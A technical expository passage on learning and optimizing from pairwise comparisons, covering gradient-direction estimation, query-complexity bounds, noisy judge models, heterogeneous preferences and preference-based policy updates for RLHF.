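Comparing the current policy θ with θ + hv, where v is a direction of length 1 and h > 0 is small, gives the correct sign of the slope ⟨∇J(θ), v⟩ whenever the slope exceeds Lh/2 in absolute value. This follows from smoothness, which keeps J(θ + hv) within Lh²/2 of the linear approximation J(θ) + h⟨∇J(θ), v⟩. With L = 1 and h = 0.01, the comparison gives the correct sign for every slope above 0.005 in absolute value. A smaller h makes it possible to detect smaller slopes, and with an exact oracle h can be as small as one likes.

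A learner could act on each sign immediately, moving along v if θ + hv is better and along −v otherwise. But in high dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the alignment ρ of such a step is only about 0.8/√d on average. With d = 100 parameters, ρ is about 0.08. Since the guaranteed gain per step scales with ρ², it takes about 157 of these steps to match one step along the gradient.

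### From signs to a direction

Zhang and Li (2024), in *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions*, estimate the whole gradient direction before moving. Suppose there are two parameters and the gradient, unknown to the learner, is (2, −5). One comparison along each axis gives the signs of the slopes. The learner reverses the second axis to make both slopes positive, then makes a comparison along (1, −1) to find which is larger. The slope in that direction is 2 − 5 = −3, which is negative, so the second slope is larger. With d parameters, d − 1 such comparisons find the largest slope, as in a knockout tournament.

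A binary search then expresses every other slope as a fraction of the largest. The slope along (−1, α) is 5α − 2, so it is positive if the guess α is too high and negative if too low. It is 0.5 for α = 1/2, −0.75 for 1/4, −0.125 for 3/8 and 0.1875 for 7/16. These four comparisons place the fraction between 3/8 and 7/16. The midpoint gives the direction (0.38, −0.93), while the true one is (0.37, −0.93).

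Each further comparison halves the uncertainty about one fraction. Bringing the estimate within a distance ε of the true unit vector takes about log(d/ε) comparisons in each of the d − 1 searches, so estimating one direction takes about d·log(d/ε) comparisons in total.

Zhang and Li's 2026 revision with Xiwen Tao and two other co-authors, retitled *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, reduces this to d·log(1/ε) by choosing the axes at random. On fixed axes, the signs of the slopes alone can give a poor direction, as in signSGD when one parameter has nearly all the slope. Randomly rotating the axes spreads the slope across all of them, so the d signs give a direction whose alignment with the gradient is about 0.8. The algorithm uses this direction as its first axis and measures the other slopes as fractions of the slope along it. Because the first axis already captures much of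 the gradient, most of these fractions are small, and the binary searches can start from narrow intervals.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Roughly (1/ε)^d directions differ from one another by more than ε, and each comparison gives one bit, so identifying one of them takes about d·log(1/ε) comparisons. In tests with 100 parameters, the algorithm used 926 comparisons on average for a target error of 0.2 and 1,321 for a target of 0.01.

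Plain gradient ascent doesn't benefit from this much accuracy. With 100 signs per step and an alignment of 0.8, a learner needs about 1.57 steps, or 157 comparisons, to match one perfect step. A learner that acts on one random comparison at a time needs exactly as many comparisons. Accurate directions are worth the extra comparisons per step in faster methods, which combine the directions from many steps.

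### When only a few parameters matter

Cai and colleagues escape the factor of d by assuming that the gradient is nearly *sparse*, meaning that a few parameters account for most of it. Formally, the sum of the absolute slopes must be at most √s times the gradient's length, which is true whenever no more than s slopes differ from zero. Their estimator compares θ with θ + hz for m random directions z and records each result as y = +1 or y = −1. It then looks for the vector u that agrees best with all the results, by maximizing

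Σ y_i⟨z_i, u⟩ subject to ‖u‖₁ ≤ √s and ‖u‖ ≤ 1

The idea comes from one-bit compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that reconstructs a sparse signal from the signs of random measurements. The number of comparisons grows with s·log(2d/s). If ten parameters out of 10,000 matter (s = 10, d = 10,000), that expression is about 76. The learner can ask for all the comparisons at once, since none depends on an earlier answer. The estimator also tolerates some wrong answers.

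Under the guarantee, however, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, while a binary search needs only one more per parameter. The assumption may also fail for neural networks, given that Bernstein and colleagues measured dense gradients throughout the training of an image classifier.

In their 2026 revision, Zhang and Li test both estimators by minimizing a 100-parameter version of the Rosenbrock function. After 200 steps of preset length, their own estimator reached 2.6, close to the 3.1 reached with the exact direction, while the sparse estimator was still above 10. The test was uneven, because their estimator used more than 900 comparisons per step and the sparse estimator had only 100. The function also has no structure that would make its gradients sparse.

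### Choosing a step length

Comparisons cannot determine the length of the gradient. J and 2J rank every pair of policies the same way, but the gradient of 2J is twice as long. Any other increasing transformation of J also leaves the ranking unchanged. In the one-parameter example, the pass rate p and the parameter z rank all policies the same way, although at a pass rate of 0.1% the slope of p is 0.001 and the slope of z is 1. Comparisons therefore don't provide enough information to take an ordinary gradient step, whose length is proportional to the length of the gradient.

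One substitute is *normalized* ascent, which takes steps of preset length along the estimated direction. It has the same drawbacks as the preset steps in signSGD.

A *line search* adapts the step length to the problem. Cai and colleagues compare a step of length α with a longer one, say 2α, and keep lengthening the step until that no longer helps. If the best length is 1 and the search starts at 0.01, doubling ends at 1.28 after eight comparisons. The number of comparisons does not grow with d, so it is small next to the number needed to estimate the direction.

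### Acceleration with comparisons alone

How many comparisons a whole run needs depends on the shape of J. The strongest theorems assume that J is *concave*, shaped like a single dome, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Papers that minimize −J call the same assumption convexity. Let R be the distance from the starting policy to the best one, let ε now stand for the shortfall in J that the learner will accept, and let

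A = LR²/ε

The starting shortfall is at most LR²/2, so a learner with A = 2,500 may have to reduce it by a factor of up to 1,250.

With full gradients, ordinary ascent takes about A steps, while *accelerated* methods, which reuse information from earlier steps, take about √A. Zhang and Li proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, normalized ascent needs about dA comparisons (A steps with d comparisons each) and their cutting-plane method needs about d². The cutting-plane method uses each estimated direction to discard the downhill part of the search region, where the best policy cannot be. They left open whether comparisons allow acceleration, because the usual accelerated methods set their step sizes from the length of the gradient.

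Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, prove that they do. Their method keeps a memory vector, the sum of all the unit gradient directions so far, and repeats three operations:

1. Estimate the gradient direction at the current policy and add it to the memory vector.
2. Search along this direction for the best policy.
3. Take the plane through the starting policy that contains both the policy just found and the memory vector, and search it for the next policy.

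Comparisons are enough for all three. The searches cover one or two dimensions regardless of d, so with many parameters, most comparisons are used to estimate directions.

The proof is short if one supposes that the directions and searches are exact. Let θ_k be the policy at iteration k, Δ_k its shortfall and g_k its gradient. Because θ_k is the best policy in its plane, g_k is perpendicular to the plane, and so to the memory vector and to the displacement θ_k − θ_0. Each new unit direction is then at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones. By Pythagoras, the memory vector m has a length of only √K after K iterations, when it could have been as long as K. Concavity adds that

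Δ_k ≤ ⟨g_k, θ* − θ_k⟩ = ⟨g_k, θ* − θ_0⟩

where θ* is the best policy. Dividing by ‖g_k‖ and adding up the K iterations gives

Σ Δ_k/‖g_k‖ ≤ ⟨m, θ* − θ_0⟩ ≤ R√K

The ratio of shortfall to slope therefore averages at most R/√K, so the slope is typically at least Δ_k√K/R. The search in the second operation gains at least ‖g_k‖²/(2L), because the line it searches contains the ideal gradient step, even though that step's length is unknown. The gain per iteration is thus roughly KΔ_k²/(2LR²), which is K times what concavity guarantees for ordinary ascent. After K iterations the shortfall is at most 2LR²/K², so √(2A) iterations are enough, or 71 when A = 2,500.

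Richtárik and Mahran show that the rate still holds when the directions are estimates and the searches are approximate. The method then needs on the order of √A·[d·log(2dA) + log²(2A)] comparisons, or d√A ignoring logarithms. They also report that an automated research system reached nearly the same bound at about the same time. *LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes that system, which produced at least 100 new theorems in optimization.

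Receiving exact scores instead of comparisons would hardly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* that a learner who receives the exact value of J at every point it chooses needs on the order of d·min(d, √A) values. Two values determine the result of any comparison, so a learner who receives only comparisons needs at least half that many. For A between 32 and d², the method of Richtárik and Mahran is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, and for larger A the cutting-plane method is.

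The table gives the counts for d = 100 and A = 2,500, without logarithms or constant factors.

| Feedback | Method | Queries | d = 100, A = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Normalized ascent (Zhang and Li) | dA | 250,000 |
| Comparisons | Cutting planes (Zhang and Li) | d² | 10,000 |
| Comparisons | Subspace method (Richtárik and Mahran) | d√A | 5,000 |
| Exact values of J | Accelerated ascent (Dorn and colleagues) | d√A | 5,000 |
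| Full gradients | Accelerated ascent | √A | 50 |

These numbers illustrate how the counts grow, but a real run would need far more comparisons. With the constants that Richtárik and Mahran prescribe, the subspace method would run for 500 iterations and use 2,476 comparisons for each direction, about 1.2 million in all. The constants in the lower bound are loose too. For this d and A, the bound implies only that a learner needs more than about 30 values of J.

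### What a gradient adds to a score

Replacing exact values of J with comparisons changes the number of queries only by logarithmic factors, even though an exact value can have infinitely many digits and a comparison gives one bit. Both kinds of learner use most of their queries to find a direction in which J increases. With exact values, d + 1 evaluations at nearby points are enough to approximate the gradient, and the binary searches used with comparisons multiply that number by a logarithmic factor.

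Both learners need a factor of d more queries than one who sees the gradient, 5,000 rather than 50 in the example. A gradient contains d numbers and a score only one. In the hard problems that Dorn and colleagues construct, J is quadratic, and each exact value gives one linear measurement of a d-by-d matrix that the learner must know well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization*, had already proved the d√A bound for learners who make no random choices and search within a known ball. They point out that counting bits cannot prove the bound, because an exact number could in principle encode any amount of information. Instead, they construct a J whose values reveal little wherever the learner evaluates it.

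The gap is as wide for functions with sharp corners. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) shows that at a certain accuracy a deterministic learner needs about d² exact values, when about d gradients would be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proof, and Kerger verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

This factor of d is the formal reason to hope that critiques could outperform scores. The coffee example has only five attributes, but with a hundred, the saving could be a hundredfold. The critic would not have to specify how far to move, because the subspace method never uses the length of the gradient. Given exact directions, the method would need only its 71 iterations and a judge to make the comparisons in its searches.

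A critique provides the full saving only if it conveys the whole direction, including how much each attribute should change relative to the others. Suppose the critic mentions only the attribute with the steepest slope. If that attribute dominates, the alignment is close to 1. If all hundred slopes are equally large, the alignment is only 1/√100 = 0.1, hardly better than the 0.08 from one comparison in a random direction, and the critique no longer saves a factor of d.

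The factor also doesn't apply directly to training with REINFORCE. The theorems treat J as a black box that the learner can only evaluate at chosen settings of the parameters. In REINFORCE, the computer can calculate ∇log π(y) for every parameter at once, so a single rewarded attempt already yields a noisy estimate of the whole gradient. A critique of a language model's answer will therefore not save a factor equal to the number of parameters, which is in the billions. The size of any saving is more likely to depend on how many aspects of the answer could be at fault.

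### Without concavity

Neural-network policies do not satisfy the assumptions behind the table, because their expected reward is not concave and nobody can choose the queries so freely. The oracle compares two policies by their average reward over all prompts, whereas a human judge usually compares two answers to one prompt. The theorems also require comparisons between almost identical candidates. For A = 100, the plane search of Richtárik and Mahran must be accurate to about 5·10⁻²³ times LR², which ordinary computer arithmetic may be unable to resolve. Their method also requires knowing L and R in advance. It tolerates wrong answers if each comparison is right with a fixed probability above one half, but not if the judge becomes less reliable as the candidates get closer.

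*On Quasi-Convex Smooth Optimization Problems by a Comparison Oracle* (Gasnikov, Alkousa and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee under weaker assumptions. In terms of J, the policies above any given level of J must form a convex region, and the gradient must be nonzero everywhere except at the best policy. A bell curve meets both conditions, although it is not concave in its tails. Normalized ascent then needs about dD²/ε² comparisons, where D bounds the distance to the best policy and ε is now a distance in parameter space rather than a shortfall in J.

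For smooth functions of any shape, the aim is to find a *stationary point*, where the length of the gradient is at most ε. Zhang and Li prove that about d/ε² comparisons are enough. Up to a logarithmic factor, this matches the best method they know of that uses exact values. The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, which is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another, so J can still rise from there. With d^1.5/ε^2.5 comparisons, their method also avoids most saddle points.

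*Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of d²/ε^1.5 comparisons for functions whose curvature also changes smoothly. This is lower than d/ε² only if ε is below 1/d², or 0.0001 for d = 100. One step of the argument looks doubtful because it uses comparisons to estimate the matrix of curvatures up to scale. Near θ = 0, the functions θ + θ²/2 and θ − θ²/2 both rise with θ, so they rank nearby points identically, but one curves upward and the other downward. With more parameters, the same ambiguity affects the curvature along the gradient. The d/ε² count does not depend on estimating curvature.

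A learner that has only comparisons may pass through a stationary point without being able to tell, because it can't determine the gradient's length from them. Wang and colleagues suggest returning the best policy visited, which the learner can identify by comparing policies. That policy may still be poor, since the ranking is the same whether the top policy passes 0.1% of the time or 99.9%. The learner would need some actual scores to distinguish these cases.

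## What noisy comparisons reveal and what they hide

An exact comparison oracle picks the better of two policies even if their pass rates differ by a billionth. A human or AI judge is more likely to guess when two candidates are nearly identical. What a learner can recover from such a judge depends on how the error rate changes with the gap in quality. In one important case, the learner can get information from the errors that it couldn't get from exact answers.

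### Three models of a fallible judge

Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, describe a comparison by the probability that it is correct. An *exact* comparison is always correct. A *bounded-error* comparison is correct with probability at least p, for some fixed p above ½, however close the candidates are. A *smooth* comparison is correct with probability

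½ + Φ(gap)

where the gap is the difference in quality and Φ is a smooth function that equals zero when the gap is zero. The curve that turns gaps into probabilities is called the *link function*. In the Bradley-Terry model, the most common choice for human preferences, the better candidate wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). This is 52.5% for a gap of 0.1, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. The older Thurstone model supposes that the judge perceives each candidate's quality with a normally distributed error and picks the one that seems better.

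Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, had already covered much of this range with a single condition:

P(correct) ≥ ½ + min{δ₀, μ · gap^(κ−1)}

The constant μ scales the judge's guaranteed advantage over guessing, and δ₀ caps it. The exponent κ determines how that advantage changes as the gap between candidates narrows. With κ = 1, the condition describes bounded error. With κ = 2, the advantage shrinks in proportion to the gap, as it does in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. With κ = 4, a gap ten times smaller means a guaranteed advantage a thousand times smaller, so the judge may do little better than guessing on close candidates.

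### Repeating the question

A majority vote over repeated answers from the same judge easily removes bounded error. If each answer is right with probability p > ½, the number of answers needed grows as 1/(p − ½)² and only logarithmically with the reliability required. When each answer is right 60% of the time, about 130 answers bring the majority's error rate down to 1%. At 51%, it takes about 13,500.

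The algorithm that found a direction in 100 dimensions with 1,321 exact comparisons can also use a judge who is right 60% of the time, by repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer. It would need about 600,000 answers for a 99% chance that every majority is correct. That number grows only slightly faster than d·log(d/ε), the count for exact comparisons. As with votes among critics, the errors must be independent, and an AI judge may repeat the same mistake every time.

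### Small gaps make comparisons expensive

If the judge becomes less reliable as candidates get closer, no fixed number of repetitions is always enough. Jamieson and colleagues worked out the consequences for *strongly concave* objectives, meaning that J falls away from its peak at least as fast as some downward parabola.

To bring the shortfall in J down to ε, the learner must eventually distinguish candidates whose quality differs by about ε. With κ = 2, the judge's advantage at that gap is proportional to ε, so a reliable majority takes about 1/ε² answers. Detecting the same difference from scores with noise of a fixed size also takes about 1/ε² scores. With either kind of query, the shortfall therefore shrinks as 1/√T after T queries. Jamieson and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √(d/T), and they give a comparison-based method that comes within a factor of d of this limit,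 ignoring logarithms.

A comparison loses little information here because noise has already made most of the digits in a score unreliable. When the noise is normally distributed and its size is known, about 157 comparisons measure a small gap as precisely as 100 pairs of scores.

Noisy gradients do better than scores or comparisons, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/T. On a parabola, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the distance from the peak, while the slope is proportional to the distance. At a shortfall of 0.0001, the slope is therefore on the order of 0.01, which is much easier to detect through the same noise. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth takes 10 times as many noisy gradients, but 100 times as many scores or comparisons, or a million times as many comparisons when κ = 4.

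This is a second reason, besides the factor of d, to hope that critiques could outperform scores, but it applies only if the critic perceives slopes rather than gaps. A critic who reads one 33-word answer and notices that it is over the limit may be perceiving a slope, but one who drafts a 32-word version and asks which is better is judging the gap between two answers.

### Two users with the same comparisons

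So far, all comparisons have concerned a single objective. Feedback on a language model comes from many prompts and people, and J is an average over them. Chen and colleagues show that exact comparisons may then fail to identify even the direction in which J increases.

Suppose z measures how technical a model's answers are, and the model serves a novice, who wants less technical answers, and an expert, who wants more technical ones. If the novice cares more, the novice's loss is 3z and the expert's is −z. The average loss is z, so the model should become less technical. If the expert cares more, the novice's loss is z and the expert's is −3z. The average is then −z, so the model should become more technical. The novice always picks the less technical of two answers and the expert always picks the more technical one, so the comparisons are the same in both cases. Any rule that uses them to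 choose a direction must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however many comparisons it uses and even if each is labeled with the user who made it.

More accurate judges would not help either, since these comparisons are already perfect. So no condition that only sets a minimum accuracy, including the one in Jamieson and colleagues, can guarantee the correct direction for an average. Voting by sign failed for the same reason in the four-reader example, where one reader badly needed a longer answer.

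The same thing can happen with one judge and two prompts if a change to the policy greatly improves the answers to one prompt and slightly harms the answers to the other. A judge who compared two policies by their average effect would avoid the problem, but would have to know how large each effect is.

A scalar reward would solve this problem because it includes the intensity of each preference. If both users score answers on a common scale, and one more unit of z lowers the novice's score by three points and raises the expert's by one, the average change has the correct sign. But two people's ratings out of ten may not share a scale, and this approach also assumes that intensities exist. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) develops a theory for preferences that have only a ranking, with no underlying numerical quality. For a single ranking, its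 methods can still estimate a direction of improvement and find a most preferred option. However, the novice's and the expert's rankings alone do not define an average to improve.

### Inconsistent answers reveal intensity

Smooth noise restores the missing information about which user cares more. Suppose both users follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare the current answers with slightly less technical ones, with z lower by 0.1. If the novice cares more, the gap between the two kinds of answer is 0.3 for the novice and 0.1 for the expert. The novice then picks the less technical answer 57.4% of the time and the expert picks it 47.5% of the time, for an overall share of 52.5%. If the expert cares more, the overall share is 47.5%. About 2,200 comparisons are enough to tell the two cases apart with 99% reliability.

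People who care little about a difference contradict themselves more often, so the frequency of contradictions indicates the size of the gap. The remedy for bounded error, repeating each question and keeping only the majority answer, would erase this evidence. In both cases, the learner would record only that the novice favors less technical answers and the expert favors more technical ones.

Chen and colleagues define the *comparison gradient* G as the gradient of the probability that a nearby policy beats the current one. For a small step h in a direction v of length 1,

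P(θ + hv beats θ) ≈ ½ + h⟨G, v⟩, with G = γ∇J

where γ is the slope of Φ at zero, which is ¼ in the Bradley-Terry model. When J is an average over users or prompts, G is γ times the average gradient, so it points in the right direction.

Comparisons cannot determine γ, because doubling J and making the link function half as steep leaves every probability unchanged. This does little harm, since γ is the same at every policy and following γ∇J is therefore ordinary gradient ascent with a different step size. Unlike a bare direction, G shrinks as J levels off, so a learner can tell from smooth comparisons, but not from exact ones, when it is close to a stationary point.

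### Large gaps hide intensity again

The approximation holds only for small gaps, because every link function flattens as the probability approaches 100%. In the four-reader example, suppose each unit of extra length is worth 4 to the reader who needs it and −1 to each of the other three. Longer answers are then better on average, and under Bradley-Terry an answer 0.1 units longer wins 50.6% of comparisons. An answer a full unit longer wins only 44.7%, although its average benefit is larger.

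Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when anonymous comparisons of a fixed set of answers come from two or more types of user, no amount of data determines which answer has the highest average reward. This holds for any continuous link function relating users' rewards to their choices. In one of their examples, three equally common types of user judge short, medium and long summaries. The rewards, in that order, are 0, 1 and 4 for the first type, 4, 1 and 0 for the second, and 0, 1 and 0 for the third. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but under Bradley-Terry they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative.

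Language models are closer to the case with large gaps than to the one with small gaps. A small change in the parameters alters how often the model writes each answer, but the judge still compares two separate texts, and one may be far better than the other. The comparison gradient relies on the reward for each prompt changing smoothly with whatever the learner adjusts. This is plausible when the learner adjusts a setting such as the target length of an answer, but less so for sampled text.

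Knowing who is answering can make up for large reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues show that under Bradley-Terry, if every type of user judges every pair, the learner can recover the average reward from the unanimous verdicts alone. Suppose two answers differ by a full unit of z, and the novice prefers the less technical one by a reward gap of 3 while the expert prefers the more technical one by a gap of 1. They agree only 29% of the time, but when they do, they favor the less technical answer by 7.4 to 1, which is e raised to the difference between their gaps. If the expert has the gap of 3 and the novice the gap of 1, the ratio is reversed.

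### The cost of the comparison gradient

To estimate G, Chen and colleagues compare the current policy θ with θ + hu for many random directions u. They record C = +1 when the new policy wins and C = −1 when it loses, then average the vectors (d/2h)·C·u. When h is small, the verdicts are nearly random, so the estimate is noisy, with a variance of up to d²/(4h²) per comparison. When h is large, the curvature of J biases the estimate by an amount proportional to h in general, or to h² if J has a *Lipschitz Hessian*, meaning that its matrix of second derivatives changes at a limited rate.

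To achieve an overall error of ε, h must therefore be of order ε, or of order √ε if the Hessian is Lipschitz. Averaging away the noise then takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons, or d²/ε³ if the Hessian is Lipschitz. The table omits constants.

| Judge | What comparisons identify for one objective | What they identify for an average over users or prompts | Comparisons | d = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
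| Exact or bounded-error | Direction of ∇J | Possibly not even the direction | d·log(d/ε), for one objective | 1,000 |
| Smooth | γ∇J | γ∇J | d²/ε⁴ | 100 million |
| Smooth, Lipschitz Hessian | γ∇J | γ∇J | d²/ε³ | 10 million |

The difference arises because the binary searches require comparisons that stay reliable however close the candidates are, and exact comparisons do. With smooth noise, moving the candidates closer brings each comparison nearer to a coin flip. In 100 dimensions, a random direction captures only about a tenth of the slope. If the full slope is 1 and the candidates are a distance h = 0.1 apart, the better one wins about 50.25% of Bradley-Terry comparisons, and identifying it with 99% reliability takes more than 200,000 comparisons. Halving h quadruples that number.

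Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth. Their lower bounds are of the same order in d and ε, and apply even to a learner who knows the link function. The proof uses objectives that have different slopes at the current policy but return to the same level farther away. Comparisons between distant candidates then reveal little about the slope, and nearby candidates differ only slightly in value. Over a whole training run, reaching a point where G has length at most ε takes on the order of d²/ε⁶ noisy comparisons, or d²/ε⁵ with a Lipschitz Hessian, while about d/ε² exact comparisons are enough to find a stationary point.

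The guarantees require a limit on how steep J can be. If one candidate wins every comparison, the results would look the same even if J were ten times as steep, so without that limit, a finite number of comparisons cannot bound the error.

### When the link function is known

A learner who knows the link function can use verdicts to estimate the size of the gap between two candidates. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) does this by repeating a comparison until the outcome changes. Under Bradley-Terry, if one candidate wins four times and then loses, the estimate is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼, or about 2.08 in that candidate's favor. Individual estimates are crude, but their average is exactly the true gap. The method takes three comparisons on average when the candidates are equally good, and about ten when one wins 90% of the time. It cannot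 work with an exact judge, because the outcome never changes.

Even so, for objectives that may have sharp corners and many peaks, Chayti and colleagues' method needs about d times as many comparisons as the best method needs scores, when the gaps are similar in size to the noise. Scores do better here because they share their noise. The learner scores two nearby policies on the same random draw, such as the same prompt, so most of the noise cancels in the difference. A judge's inconsistency does not cancel in this way. Jamieson and colleagues, who found comparisons and noisy scores equally good, assumed independent noise in every score. That assumption is less favorable to scalar reward than the conditions in much of real training.

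### Dueling convex optimization

*Dueling convex optimization* is the search for the peak of a concave J (or the minimum of a convex loss) through noisy comparisons, or duels. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) presents a method that does not require knowing the exact link function. The method draws a random direction, compares two policies on opposite sides of the current one along that direction, and moves a preset distance toward the winner.

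The number of comparisons needed depends on how the link function behaves near zero. If the judge's advantage over chance is proportional to the gap to the power q (Jamieson's κ − 1), the average move points roughly along the gradient, and its length scales as the slope to the power q. For an exact judge, q is 0 and the average move does not shrink with the slope. For Bradley-Terry, q is 1 and the method behaves like ordinary gradient ascent. If q is 3, the average move almost vanishes on gentle slopes.

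With an exact judge, the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in J. With a linear or Bradley-Terry link it grows as 1/ε³, and the general bound for a link of degree q is 1/ε^(4q). Halving the shortfall takes twice as many comparisons with an exact judge, 8 times as many under Bradley-Terry and up to 4,096 times as many when q is 3. Strong concavity reduces the general bound to 1/ε^(2q), which matches the lower bound that Jamieson and colleagues proved. Setting the method's step sizes still requires knowing q and the scale of the advantage.

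*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) allows the objective to change in every round, as it would if users' tastes or tasks shifted. Performance is measured by *regret*, the total shortfall of the policies shown to the judge relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ignoring logarithms, regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4) for concave objectives, T^(2/3) if they are also either smooth or strongly concave, and √T if they are both. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants too, the average shortfall per round would be about 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, respectively. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, had already proved a rate of about √T for a fixed objective that is both smooth and strongly concave, with regret measured in probabilities of winning.

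Lu and colleagues assume that the learner knows γ, though it cannot infer γ from comparisons. In their simplest method, γ only scales the steps, so a moderately wrong value would act like a poorly chosen step size. They also need γ to be above zero, which rules out judges who cannot detect small differences.

### Asking for more than one verdict at a time

A judge could also compare several pairs at once or pick the best of several candidates. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) shows that comparing m pairs in parallel cuts the number of rounds by a factor of m, up to the number of dimensions, while picking the best of m candidates cuts it only by a factor of about log m. Matching lower bounds show that neither factor can be improved.

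Learning which of 16 candidates is best provides at most four bits of information, the same maximum as four pairwise comparisons. A well-chosen set of candidates can provide all four bits. For example, the learner can create each candidate by taking a small step forward or backward along each of four directions, using all 16 combinations. If J is nearly linear at that scale, the winner reveals the sign of the slope along each direction.

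These results assume that the judge picks the true winner, or errs at a fixed rate so that repeating the comparison can correct the errors. Earlier work on choosing from a finite set of options found that comparing more options at once gave no speedup when judges followed the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to comparisons of more than two options. In that model, adding options also makes the judge's choice more random, which cancels the benefit.

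### What a critic's errors must look like

A critic who says "shorter" is in effect comparing the answer with a slightly shorter one. The guarantees that require few comparisons apply if the critic's accuracy exceeds one half by a fixed margin, even when the answer is only one word over the limit, and if the errors are independent across repetitions. A critic who estimates length by eye fails the accuracy condition near the limit. A program that counts words meets it, but its verdicts don't measure how much each change matters, so averaging them across prompts may give the wrong direction.

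The comparison gradient requires an inconsistent critic whose probability of giving each verdict rises smoothly with the gap, and γ must be the same for every user and prompt. Suppose the novice cares three times as much as the expert but answers so carelessly that γ is 0.05 for the novice and 0.25 for the expert. The novice then contributes 0.15 to the comparison gradient and the expert contributes 0.25, so the model becomes more technical when it should become less so. An AI critic that returns the same verdict every time has no inconsistency to measure, so it would have to grade its remarks instead.

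There is some evidence that human judgments have the required pattern. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compare the same pairs of answers and rate how strongly they prefer one. When annotators agreed on which answer was better, a held-out annotator was more likely to agree with them if their preference was stronger. The test excludes pairs on which those annotators disagreed, where errors are probably most common. It also cannot distinguish a larger gap in quality from a gap that is only larger relative to the noise on that prompt, so it does not show whether γ is the same across prompts.

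## Updating a policy from preferences, approval and corrections

A person training a robot or a game-playing program sees the policy only through *trajectories*, each the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. Chance affects trajectories, so the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next. An early action can also matter many steps later. People can say which of two trajectories they prefer, approve or disapprove of single actions, or nudge the robot while it moves. Each kind of feedback needs its own method for updating the policy.

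### Estimating a slope from preferences

Most systems that learn from human preferences first fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts a score for any attempt, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do without the reward model. Each of their updates has five steps:

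1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and create a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies to get N pairs of trajectories, one from each policy.
3. Show every pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the second policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap with the inverse of the link function, and average the N gaps to estimate J(θ + μv) − J(θ).
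5. Add (d/μ) · (average gap) · v, times a step size, to θ.

Suppose three pairs have shares of 60%, 45% and 70%. Under Bradley-Terry, a share p corresponds to a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the gaps are 0.41, −0.20 and 0.85, which average 0.35. With μ = 0.1, J rises by about 3.5 per unit of distance along v.

The method converts each pair's vote share into a gap before averaging, and this order matters. Suppose four pairs have true gaps of 4, −1, −1 and −1, as in the four-reader example. Pooling the votes would again make the better option look worse, but converting each pair's share first recovers the four gaps, which average 0.25. The method can therefore handle large gaps between trajectories, which distort the comparison gradient. It cannot correct for disagreement between people in this way, because its model assumes that all M judges share the same underlying reward. If the four readers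 judged a single pair, the method would pool their votes before converting them, and the estimate would have the wrong sign.

The proof of convergence assumes that J is smooth, that the learner knows the link function, and that the inverse of this function has a bounded slope. The expected squared length of the gradient, at a policy picked at random from the run, is then at most of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

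where T is the number of updates, H is the number of actions in a trajectory, and a trajectory's reward lies between 0 and H. The last term reflects luck in the sampled trajectories. The middle term comes from the finite size of the panel. A share based on M votes is slightly off, and the curved inverse link turns this into a bias that neither more updates nor more pairs will remove. Dividing by μ magnifies the bias, so the two policies must not be too similar.

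Bringing the gradient's squared length below ε takes on the order of (d⁸H³/ε⁵)·log(d/ε) verdicts, and halving ε takes about 32 times as many. With 100 parameters, d⁸ alone is 10¹⁶. The theorem treats the slope of the inverse link as a constant, but under Bradley-Terry it is about e^H at a gap of H, or 485 million for H = 20. The theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which a poor policy can also have.

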